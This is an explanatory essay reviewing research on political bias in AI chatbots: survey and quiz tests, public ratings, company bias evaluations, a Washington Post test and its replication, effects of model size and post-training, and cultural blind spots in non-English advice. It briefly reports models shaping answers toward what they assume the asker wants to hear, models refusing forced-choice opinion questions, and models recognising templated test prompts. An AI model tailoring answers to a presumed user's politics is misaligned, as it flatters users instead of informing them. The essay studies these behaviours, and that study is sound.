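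Forcing a chatbot to choose an answer can also make a quiz record a political opinion that the chatbot didn't express. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with the Compass and a Pew quiz. If a chatbot declined to answer, it was told to choose one of the options, up to five times. Most answered after one or two reminders, but Gemini consistently refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused too, and when it did choose, it sometimes added that the choice was arbitrary. The two quizzes also gave different results for Grok, which had moved to the right on the Compass since an earlier test but came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz.

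### The presumed auditor

Törnberg and Schimmel found what I think is a deeper problem. They asked models the 500 Pew survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans, with and without a one-line introduction such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." For each question, they checked whether the model's answers were closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents.

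Without an introduction, the six models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. The conservative introduction cut this to 14–43%, and a matching introduction from a "progressive Democrat" raised it to 85–93%. Törnberg and Schimmel also used a more sensitive measure, which compares whole distributions of answers, and found that the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

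Their explanation is that the models adapt to whoever seems to be asking, and assume by default that this person wants a left-leaning answer. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, a pollster or an academic in 94% of replies, often because of the multiple-choice format. Telling the models that a university researcher was asking barely changed the results. In another test, the models had to say which option the asker wanted to hear. They picked the Democratic one 75% of the time with no introduction, 87% with the progressive introduction and 19% with the conservative one.

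The swing is too large to dismiss, but its explanation is less certain. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could almost be a request for a conservative's view. However, introducing the askers as researchers from a conservative or a progressive think tank produced a smaller version of the same pattern, and those introductions do not have this ambiguity. A left-leaning model may also predict that other people want left-leaning answers, in which case the 75% would be a result of the lean, not its cause. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the default lean is real. Their experiment rules out the idea that a model has one fixed position that a questionnaire can measure.

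### Principles and concrete proposals

Models may also answer differently when asked about an actual proposal rather than a one-line statement. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this with Swiss politics. On Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, 66 models generally agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. Barmettler then had eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, vote yes or no on 48 federal referendums after giving them the summaries from the official booklets sent to voters. Most of the eight agreed best with centre and centre-right parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

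Two models voted no on most proposals, Grok 4.20 on 45 of 48 and Mistral's model on 40. Each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. If most of the proposals had been progressive, both models would have looked conservative.

The result may be flawed because GPT-5.4 could have memorised many of the referendum outcomes from its training text. The referendums took place between March 2021 and March 2026, and the model voted with the Swiss majority in 47 of the 48. A model that repeats outcomes will look about as centrist as the electorate. Concrete proposals also don't always remove the lean. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had older and mostly small models vote on thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They still placed the models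 on the centre-left.

### Asking the public

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, of Dartmouth College and Stanford University, asked ordinary readers to judge what counts as slanted. They put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from these readers' head-to-head comparisons of the answers.

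Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's models, which were indistinguishable from neutral on average. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and better.

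The study's best evidence of a slant to the left is that Democrats and Republicans both saw one. If people were only reacting to answers they disliked, Democrats should not have seen it. The questions also mostly concern values, so readers were not simply mistaking unwelcome facts for opinions. For example, one answer from an Alibaba model supported abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers reasonably rated this answer as left-leaning.

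But readers won't notice when an answer leaves out a fact they have never heard of, and they judge neutrality by the middle of American public opinion at the time. Hall concedes that people may find an incorrect answer neutral or a correct one slanted.

### Opposite requests

Readers' ratings still don't show whether a chatbot would help both sides equally, as in the example of two speeches on gun control. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of this that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of thing, such as a persuasive essay or a funny story, from two opposed political viewpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the two responses together. The main score is for even-handedness, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also records refusals and checks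 whether each response acknowledges the other side's arguments.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic tested its own models using a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, and tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. This may have lowered GPT-5's score by a few points, although Gemini still scored highest.

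In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects to using models to grade bias, comparing it to letting students grade their own exams. A model with a slant may not recognise the same slant in an answer, and he reports that models' ratings of bias often differ from the public's. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of the pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This shows that different models apply the instructions consistently, but it does not answer Hall's objection, because two models could share a slant. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

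Grok's ranking depends heavily on the method used. In ratings that Hall's team collected in late summer 2025, the public judged Grok the most left-slanted of the major models, yet Grok 4 came second in Anthropic's test for even-handedness a few weeks later. Both results can be right, because a model can write equally well for two parties and reveal a slant only when asked for its opinions.

### Loaded questions

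OpenAI's test examines how a chatbot responds when the user is already angry. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics: one neutral, two mildly slanted and two emotionally charged. On immigration, the charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control", while the charged liberal one refers to "racist border militarization". GPT-5 grades each reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It checks whether the reply dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, states a political opinion as the model's own, covers only one side, or refuses without a good reason.

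By this measure, the GPT-5 models were about 30% less biased than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. These scores are useful for comparing versions but mean little on their own, since even the reference answers OpenAI wrote do not score zero. Brookings also criticizes OpenAI for explaining little about how it developed the questions and for giving outsiders no way to repeat the test.

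The score counts bias in either direction, so it cannot show on its own whether a model leans left. One clue is that charged liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This looks like the opposite of what Törnberg and Schimmel found, but a default position somewhat to the left would fit both results. A push from the left would move such a model further from the middle, while a push from the right would first bring it back towards the middle, even though it could move the model a greater distance overall.

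### The Washington Post test and its replication

The Post took its questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall but scored the answers differently. A reporter read each answer and marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the share of exclusively left-leaning answers was 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers. GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once.

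OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use Claude. A critic of the test then repeated it on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing the Post's conditions one after another. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43.3% |
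| Replication with the Post's instructions | similar to the Post's | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The thirty-word limit matters because it often leaves a model room for only one argument. The other instructions were to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, not mention the instructions, and "not give the essay a title". When the critic tested these separately, the line about the title seemed to matter more than the reading level, but the differences were within the margin of error. If that line did have an effect, it was probably because of the word "essay", since a school essay usually argues for something. The word may then also have affected the public's ratings, because Westwood and his colleagues gave the models the same instructions with a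 longer word limit.

In the last step, the critic changed the questions instead of the instructions. One of the Post's questions was whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources. The Post treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would reject it. The critic kept only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Judging by the published counts, 19 of the 30 questions remained, and the 11 removed had produced about 70% of GPT-5.5's one-sided answers and all of Claude's.

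I find the objection to the fringe questions convincing. Opposing wars of conquest is not evidence of left-wing bias, and a test that treats it as bias gives a better score to a chatbot that argues for conquest, as Gemini did. But the 30% threshold is also somebody's decision about which disputes are live. About 18 points of the drop from 80% to 15.8% come from asking different questions, so the prompt alone doesn't account for the full drop.

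The replication better explains why so many answers gave only one side than why that side was nearly always the left. If a model has no lean, its short answers should favour the right about as often as the left. Even in the most generous condition, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 15.8% of the time and both sides 81.1% of the time, which leaves at most 3.1% for right-only answers. Gemini was also able to present both sides within the word limit.

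An answer can mention both sides and still favour one, so the critic had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the answers more strictly. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of its answers, and in 21.1% it failed to present the right's arguments in any substance. Claude Opus 4.8 showed at least some preference for the left in 29.5% of its answers, and all of its answers gave right-leaning views real consideration. The answers were also rated separately on their overall position. By that measure, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly so. Of Claude's answers, 15.8% were centre-left, none were further left, and 81.1% were even-handed.

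These judges come from the same two companies as the models they judged, so Hall's objection applies again. It is weaker for the simple labels than for the subtler ratings, because GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the Post's reporter on the simple labels for 178 of 180 answers. Some of the remaining lean may also come from the wording of the questions. One asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", and few conservatives would describe their position that way.

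### Writing tasks in a Swedish election

People often ask chatbots to write something instead of asking for an opinion. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Chalmers University of Technology, tested six models on such requests before the Swedish election of September 2026. It combined 107 political proposals, most of them from Swedish voting-advice websites, with 77 writing tasks such as an essay, a speech or a social media post. Each combination had three versions (neutral, in favour and against), which made 24,717 requests per model and 148,302 in all.

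Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into refusals and five grades from "only pro" to "only con". The researchers gave the grades values from +2 to −2 and averaged them for each proposal. When asked neutrally about a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts that were only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, so its position was:

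(2·11 + 1·1 + 0·25 − 1·17 − 2·20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also differed clearly on several other proposals about gender, migration and crime:

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and school staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
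| Deport foreign nationals at once, even for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |

OpenAI's model wrote balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, but Grok was almost as close to the conservative Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes Bruinsma as saying that the models "often end up somewhere towards the middle".

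That wording slightly overstates the results. On average, the five other models supported both a third legal gender and repealing the law that lets people change their legal gender. No model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals when the request was neutral. Apparently the models tend to argue for whatever the user names. That is a sensible reading of "write a speech about lowering taxes", but it is little evidence of their politics. A model that does this for both left-wing and right-wing proposals will end up in the middle.

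The distances to the parties have the same weakness. The parties' positions are all −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that wrote only balanced texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The models' actual distances ranged from 1.45 to 1.92, so none was really close to any party. Grok's difference from the others is more reliable, because all six models received the same requests and Grok differed in the conservative direction whether that meant supporting a proposal or opposing it. However, researchers had not yet checked the automatic sorting against human readers' judgments.

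Writing tasks come closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire does, but models may still recognise them as tests. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that models used as judges could distinguish templated requests from real ones, more sharply than people could. It is unknown whether this changes what a model writes. The Swedish study also left out earlier conversation, which could matter a great deal if Törnberg and Schimmel are right about how models adapt to the user.

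### What holds across the methods

Most leading chatbots lean left by default when Americans ask them direct political questions. Questionnaires, ratings by members of both parties, the Post's test and a critic's rescoring of that test all show this lean. The last three share many of their questions, so they are not fully independent, but Pew's survey items are separate and show the same lean. In May 2026 the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right.

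The size of the lean is much less certain. For GPT-5.5 alone, the figure can be 80%, 72.6%, 34% or 15.8%, depending on the instructions, the questions and whether a mild preference counts. Anyone who quotes a single number for a chatbot's bias should also describe the prompts and the scoring rule.

Most of the models are also willing to write for either side. Four of the six in Anthropic's test scored at least 94%, and in the Swedish study all six followed explicit instructions to argue for or against a proposal in more than 80% of cases. A model can lean left by default and still treat opposed requests roughly equally.

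Companies' rankings vary somewhat from test to test. Google's models were the most balanced, or nearly so, in the public's ratings, Anthropic's test and the Post's, but OpenAI's models wrote balanced texts more often than Google's in Sweden. Grok's results depend heavily on the topic and the version. In the Post's test, it gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones, but on transgender rights it gave only the right-leaning position, which fits its conservative answers on gender in Sweden. Arya was the most conservative chatbot in the Brookings quizzes but gave mostly left-leaning arguments in the Post's test, perhaps because its developers had trained it more thoroughly to pick conservative options than to write conservative answers.

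We can test the claim that capability entails neutrality without knowing the exact size of the lean. GPT-5.5 was a highly capable model, yet nearly three-quarters of its answers still favored the left's arguments after a critic removed the conditions most likely to exaggerate the effect. Unless the judges were badly mistaken, that refutes the strong version of the claim, at least for balance of content.

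## Do larger and more capable models lean less?

GPT-5.5 is a counterexample to the claim that capability guarantees neutrality, but models could still lean less on average as they improve. Most researchers who compared small and large models on political questionnaires found instead that larger models lean further left, or at least more consistently left. There are exceptions, and the results for successive generations of commercial chatbots are mixed.

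### Size, skill, age and training

People who say that "better" models are more neutral may mean any of four things by "better". The first is size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model); "8B" in a model's name stands for eight billion. The second is benchmark skill, a model's score on standard tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The third is release date, which matters because developers keep changing their training text and methods. The fourth is post-training, which can change a model's political answers without adding parameters.

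All four tend to rise together, since a company's newest model is often its largest and most carefully post-trained, but one can rise while another falls. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open models summarise groups of news articles. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored slightly lower on a measure of factual consistency with 72 billion parameters (0.429) than with 7 billion (0.473).

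The best available way to isolate the effect of size is to compare a small and a large model from the same family and generation, because a developer usually makes both with similar data and methods. The comparison is imperfect because few developers publish enough detail to confirm that the post-training was the same.

### The German voting-advice test

Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that size increases political bias, in *Large Means Left*. They used the Wahl-O-Mat, a website where German voters compare their opinions with the parties' official positions before an election. The 2025 edition has 38 statements, such as "A general speed limit should apply on all highways". Exler and colleagues put these to seven open models in German and English, and told each model to give its own opinion by answering only yes, neutral or no.

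The website's agreement formula codes yes as 0, neutral as 1 and no as 2. For a party p and a model l, it is:

Agreement(p, l) = (1/N) · Σ [1 − ½ · |A − B|]

A is the party's answer to a statement, B is the model's answer, and N is the number of statements. The model gets one point if the two answers match, half a point if only one of them is neutral, and no points if one is yes and the other is no. A model that matches a party on 19 of the 38 statements and contradicts it on the rest has an agreement of 50%.

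To turn these percentages into a single left–right position, Exler and colleagues imagined a parliament in which each party's seats are proportional to the model's agreement with it. They then calculated:

θ = Σ(p·n) / Σn

Here n is a party's number of seats and p is now its position in the chamber: −1 for Die Linke, −0.5 for the Social Democrats (SPD), 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the conservative CDU/CSU and 1 for the far-right AfD. Suppose a model gives these parties 24, 23, 23, 17 and 13% of the seats. The sum is −24 − 11.5 + 0 + 8.5 + 13 = −14, so θ is −14%, or 14% to the left.

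Scores on this scale look small because every party gets seats, even those the model mostly disagrees with. In English, Llama 3 70B agreed with Die Linke 79% of the time and with the AfD 25%, yet its θ is only −25%.

All seven models were left of zero. The average deviation was 9% for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion, and 22% for those with 70 billion. Applying the formula to the published agreement scores, after correcting what appears to be a misprint in three of them, gives the following figures for each model:

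| Model | Left of zero, German | Left of zero, English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.1% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 15.0% | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Simplescaling S1 32B | 13.0% | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.9% | 21.5% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.8% | 24.8% | 23.8% |

Seven models are too few to establish a general rule, and the difference between small and medium models depends heavily on Mistral. In English, Mistral answered "neutral" to all but three statements. A model that always answers "neutral" agrees about 50% with every party and gets a θ of about zero, whatever lean it might show if pressed. Without Mistral, the small models average 12%, only two points below the 32B models. Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek R1 are nearly tied despite a fourfold difference in size.

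The Llama pairs are better evidence. From the small version to the large one, the average lean grew by about 8 points in Llama 2 and 11 points in Llama 3. A drop in "neutral" answers doesn't explain the Llama 3 difference in English, where neither model gave any neutral answers and the larger one still leaned almost twice as far left (24.8% against 12.7%). The newer generation also leaned about 3 points further left than the older one at similar sizes.

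The ordering of the parties is debatable because it follows the seating plan, which puts the Greens in the exact middle, although Exler and colleagues themselves describe the party as centre-left. This matters little for the comparison by size. Swapping the Greens and the SPD changes no model's average by more than a point, because the models agree about equally with both. Moving the Greens level with the SPD would shift every score 10 to 13 points to the left, but would hardly change the gaps between models. So the test is much better at showing which model is further left than how far any model is from neutral.

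### Why small models look moderate

A larger test with a different questionnaire found a similar pattern. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models from three families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse) on the Political Compass, in 14 languages and with 11 wordings of the prompt. In each family, the larger models were further towards the libertarian left. Aya Expanse 8B's answers were scattered around the centre and across several quarters of the compass, depending on the language. The 32B version's answers clustered tightly on the libertarian left in nearly all the languages.

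The pattern was less clear in Turkish, Polish, Slovenian and Persian. In Turkish, the small Aya model was well inside the authoritarian right, and the large one was closer to the centre. Someone who tested these two models only in Turkish could conclude that size makes a model more moderate, the opposite of what they would conclude from testing in English.

The general trend could mean that larger models lean more strongly, or that small models lean about as much but answer too erratically for it to show. The second reading is plausible because random answers to the Compass average out at the centre. To investigate, Debevc and colleagues counted how many of each model's individual answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, which would be 50% by chance. On economic questions, the share rose from 50% in the smallest Gemma 3 model (1B) to 71% in the largest (27B), and from 55% to 67%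 across the Qwen 3 models. It rose with every step in size in both families, and the ordering was the same on social questions.

The 1B model's answers had no detectable direction, so its central position is almost no evidence about its politics. A model can lean consistently only if it can identify what each statement implies, and larger models are better at that. This difference in ability probably explains part of the trend in the other two studies too, though a model as competent as Llama 3 8B was surely not just guessing.

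Either reading is bad news for the idea that scale removes a lean.

### Agreement is not neutrality

Capable models do become more alike in what they prefer, which could look like convergence on an impartial view. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied 23 models with a list of 500 possible events, from "You receive a pet parrot" to "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeatedly showed a model two events and asked which it would prefer, swapping the order to cancel out any habit of picking the first option. They then fitted a standard statistical model of choice:

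P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Here μ(x) is the average value that a model's choices imply for event x, and σ(x) is how much that value varies. Φ converts the gap into a probability, so a gap of zero gives 50%. Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's list of values as a vector and measured how closely different models' vectors point in the same direction. The higher two models scored on MMLU, the more similar their vectors tended to be. They suspect this is because the models were pretrained on overlapping text, but they did not test this.

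Under this formula, models can have similar values without being neutral. If two models both assign 0.8 to stricter gun laws and −0.8 to looser ones, with σ equal to 1 for each, their values are identical, but each picks stricter laws about 87% of the time. A neutral model in this kind of test would value the two policies equally and choose each half the time. If anything, the trend was away from indifference, because larger models were more decisive across the 500 events, though few of these were party-political.

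Mazeika and colleagues separately compared models' preferences on 150 American policy proposals with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages. The models sat close together, in a position the researchers considered consistent with earlier reports of a left lean. Another model had simulated the politicians' preferences, so the distances between models and politicians are less reliable than the distances among the models.

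Capable models also do not all converge on the same political position. *PoliticsBench* (2026) rated eight models in role-played political scenarios on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven had averages between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But its scores varied far more between scenarios than most of the others' did, and an average near zero can come from strong leans in both directions.

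### Where size made no difference, or changed direction

Llama 3.1 appears to be a counterexample to the claim that size always pushes models to the left. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked models to vote on bills from the US Congress and compared the votes with those of real members. Llama 3.1 voted more often with Democrats at 8B but more often with Republicans at 70B.

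The reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most models were fairly close to the line between the parties, so a small change in their votes could move them across it. Aldahoul and colleagues also note that a bill's text rarely makes clear which side is the conservative one. Their two ways of analysing the votes sometimes give conflicting results. Llama 3.2 1B was among the most Republican-leaning models by one method and among the most liberal by the other. Its votes depended so much on the order of the options that they were no more consistent than chance. The Llama 3.1 models were much more consistent, but the example shows how easily this task can make random votes look partisan.

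Results for the newest of the 43 models in the study give mixed support to the hopeful view. On bills and Supreme Court cases, recent models such as GLM 5 Turbo and Qwen 3.5 35B were among the least liberal, while small, older models such as Llama 3.2 1B and Calme 3.3 3B were among the most liberal. But when Aldahoul and colleagues asked 46 questions from a large survey of American voters, GLM 5 Turbo was among the most liberal models, further left than the average strong Democrat. If it had one stable political position that improved with capability, it should not have moved from one end of the ranking to the other.

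On the survey, the company that made a model seems to have mattered more than the model's size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 were both among the least liberal models, alongside Microsoft's much older Phi 3.5 MoE, while GPT-4o was among the most liberal. Every model was on the Democratic side of the scale.

When a model summarises a text, it isn't asked for its own opinion. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B scored about the same for neutrality, 4.66 and 4.40 out of 5, when summarising speeches in Congress under a neutral prompt.

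Huang and colleagues found that mid-sized models scored best when summarising news articles about the same event from left, centre and right-wing outlets. They scored the summaries on five measures, including the share of neutral sentences, how evenly the summary represented the three groups, and whether it described people as favourably as the articles had. Larger models generally beat the very smallest, but Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had the best all-round results, ahead of the largest model in each family.

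These scores depend partly on the kind of fairness one wants. If three of four articles come from left-wing outlets, a summary cannot both represent the groups equally and keep the original proportions. The scores also come from automatic classifiers, one of which labels single sentences as left, centre or right. Even so, the results offer little support for the view that developers can achieve political fairness just by making a model larger.

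### Skill or deliberate training?

The best evidence on post-training comes from Aldahoul and colleagues, who held size constant by comparing three models before and after the training that turned them into chatbots. On their scale, negative numbers are liberal, and strong Democrats in the 2022 voter survey averaged about −3.1. The Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 models started near the centre, while Llama 3.1 70B started somewhat to the left. Post-training moved them left by 3.4, 2.9 and 1.0 points respectively, and all three ended near −2.75, even though the Llama model is ten times the size of the Qwen model.

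This is a strong result for these three families, but it doesn't prove that pretraining contributes nothing to the lean. The untuned models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, and post-training may have both made an existing tendency more consistent and added to it. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 already leaned before post-training, which suggests that model families differ.

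If ordinary post-training can create or strengthen a lean, training aimed at neutrality should be able to reduce one. OpenAI's models offer some evidence of improvement between generations. Aldahoul and colleagues took political questions that Americans had asked ChatGPT and had three other models label the replies as liberal, conservative or neutral. Liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones by 8.6 percentage points for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and by 2.1 points for GPT-4.

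The two models had answered questions from different users, so some of the improvement may come from differences in topic. A model can also give more neutral replies without becoming more balanced. After GPT-3.5 was updated in June 2023, 86.7% of its replies were neutral, the highest share of the versions compared, but only 1.9% were conservative, and the gap between liberal and conservative replies stayed about as large as in March.

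Aldahoul and colleagues gave the same questions to five recent models from other companies, and all five leaned further towards liberal replies than the original ChatGPT answers, which had a combined gap of 6.3 points. The gap was 7.1 points for Grok 4.1 Fast, 14.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23.5 for Mistral Large 3. The judges often disagreed with one another, and the comparison included no recent GPT model, so it can't show whether OpenAI's own progress continued. But this kind of lean evidently did not decline steadily as models across the industry became more capable over several years.

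GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's older models on the company's own test of loaded questions, but OpenAI changed both reasoning and political training between them, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. The Post's results for GPT-5.5 can't separate them either, because they come from a different test with different rules.

Anthropic says it deliberately trains Claude to be even-handed and gives it character traits meant to support this. According to Fortune (2025), the company also rewrote Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and require neutral terms. Under the prompt, Claude should be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that the people who hold it would accept the description as their own.

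The scores in Anthropic's test of opposite requests are compatible with training being the main cause. Claude Opus 4.1 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored within a point of each other, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a large and fairly recent model, scored far lower. Gemini did well on that test and, a generation later, on the Post's, but results from two different tests do not show that it improved. A new generation can also change the direction of a model's lean, as when Grok moved to the right on the Compass from one version to the next.

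Capability and training may well work together to reduce political bias. According to the self-correction argument, a more capable model should be better at following an instruction to be fair. Mazeika and colleagues reduced political bias by training a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, so training can correct a lean once somebody has chosen a target.

Two experiments with open models show that ability alone is not enough to make a model neutral. Huang and colleagues asked the largest model in each family to pick the fairest of several summaries. This improved one of the five measures with Llama 3, changed almost nothing with Qwen 2.5, and made most of the measures worse with Gemma 3. Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma 3 model to answer the Compass as a centrist. On the economic questions, the share of "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" answers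 fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of answers that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%.

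## What cultural and national blind spots do widely used models have?

A model could score in the centre of American politics and still treat American habits as universal. Barkin (2026), in *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, describes an Indonesian friend who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. The reply, in flawless Indonesian and an appropriate tone, advised the friend to put his own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, thinks the advice rested on American assumptions, since Indonesians tend to care more about consensus and harmony in the family. The friend noticed the mismatch, but many users might not.

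A blind spot is a perspective, fact or group that a model regularly leaves out or misjudges without signalling it. Blind spots can come from missing data, a developer's choice, or a developer's legal duty. Greater capability might make up for thin data, but there is no obvious reason it would remove blind spots that come from the developer's choices or the law.

### Knowing a word without using it

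Barkin asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about education, responsibility, well-being and several Indonesian concepts, in both English and Indonesian. The answers about *pendidikan* (education) consistently covered individual development, critical thinking and preparation for the labour market, but mostly left out ethical discipline, which Indonesian schooling has long emphasised.

The result for *malu*, usually translated as "shame" or "embarrassment", is more revealing. Anthropologists describe something closer to a shared social awareness. A person might feel *malu* after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. The models mentioned this social side when Barkin asked for a definition, but all three used the English meaning when a question only included the word in a description of a situation. One answer treated *malu* as a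 normal emotional reaction to manage through self-reflection and confidence-building.

So the models had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it. A quiz on everyday Indonesian customs could have failed to reveal the problem, because a model that defines malu correctly would pass.

Missing data is still part of the explanation. According to Barkin, about 89.7% of the training text for Meta's Llama 2 was in English, and only about 5% of the text for Llama 3 was in other languages. Arabic, the fifth most spoken language, makes up less than 1% of large training collections. These Llama models are old, and the makers of the main commercial chatbots don't publish such figures. Even a small share of an enormous collection is a lot of text, evidently enough for a model to learn perfect grammar. Barkin also cites a University of Oxford study that found models routinely do their core reasoning in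 English and then translate the result. If so, a model could keep improving at Indonesian without its advice reflecting Indonesian culture any better.

Developers' choices also contribute to these blind spots, because it is much cheaper to train one model mostly on the English-language web and sell it everywhere than to build a model for each culture. Regional projects such as SEA-LION, for Southeast Asia, start from American models and add local vocabulary and information. When a user asks about a disagreement at work, Chinese models tend to recommend silence or indirect phrasing, while Western models tend to recommend correcting the colleague directly in private. A more capable model should define malu better and may be better at noticing when the concept is relevant. But if raters in post-training prefer the advice about boundaries, a more capable model will give that advice more reliably.

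Barkin's article gives examples rather than scores, and one scholar's account of what Indonesians value is open to dispute. The World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about family, religion and authority, could serve as a baseline. Researchers could ask a model those questions in Indonesian and check whether its answers are closer to those of Indonesians or Americans. But a national average is a poor guide to one person's family. An Indonesian whose brother keeps stealing from her may want to hear that she can break off contact, and a chatbot that assumed she wanted harmony would be stereotyping her.

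Adapting advice to a user's culture also conflicts with uniform neutrality, the standard that a system should give about the same answer whatever it knows about the user. A chatbot that gave Indonesians and Americans different family advice would fail that standard, but to give them the same advice it would have to choose whose assumptions to use. It could avoid some of this difficulty by asking what the user hopes to preserve.

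People have long adapted foreign material to their own values. Barkin mentions Muslim viewers in the Nigerian city of Kano, who interpreted Bollywood films as supporting local ideas of propriety. Those viewers knew the films were Indian, but the origin of a chatbot's advice is less visible when the advice is in the user's own language and the chatbot seems attentive.

### When only the language changes

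Several studies suggest that the language of a question affects a model's answer, so models may not always work from American assumptions. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) describes research from the MIT Sloan School of Management in which models gave answers more focused on relationships and context to prompts in Chinese, and more individualistic and analytical answers to prompts in English. This result and Barkin's finding can both be true, because a model's answers can move towards the user's culture without fully matching it. Models also have far more text to learn from in Chinese than in Indonesian.

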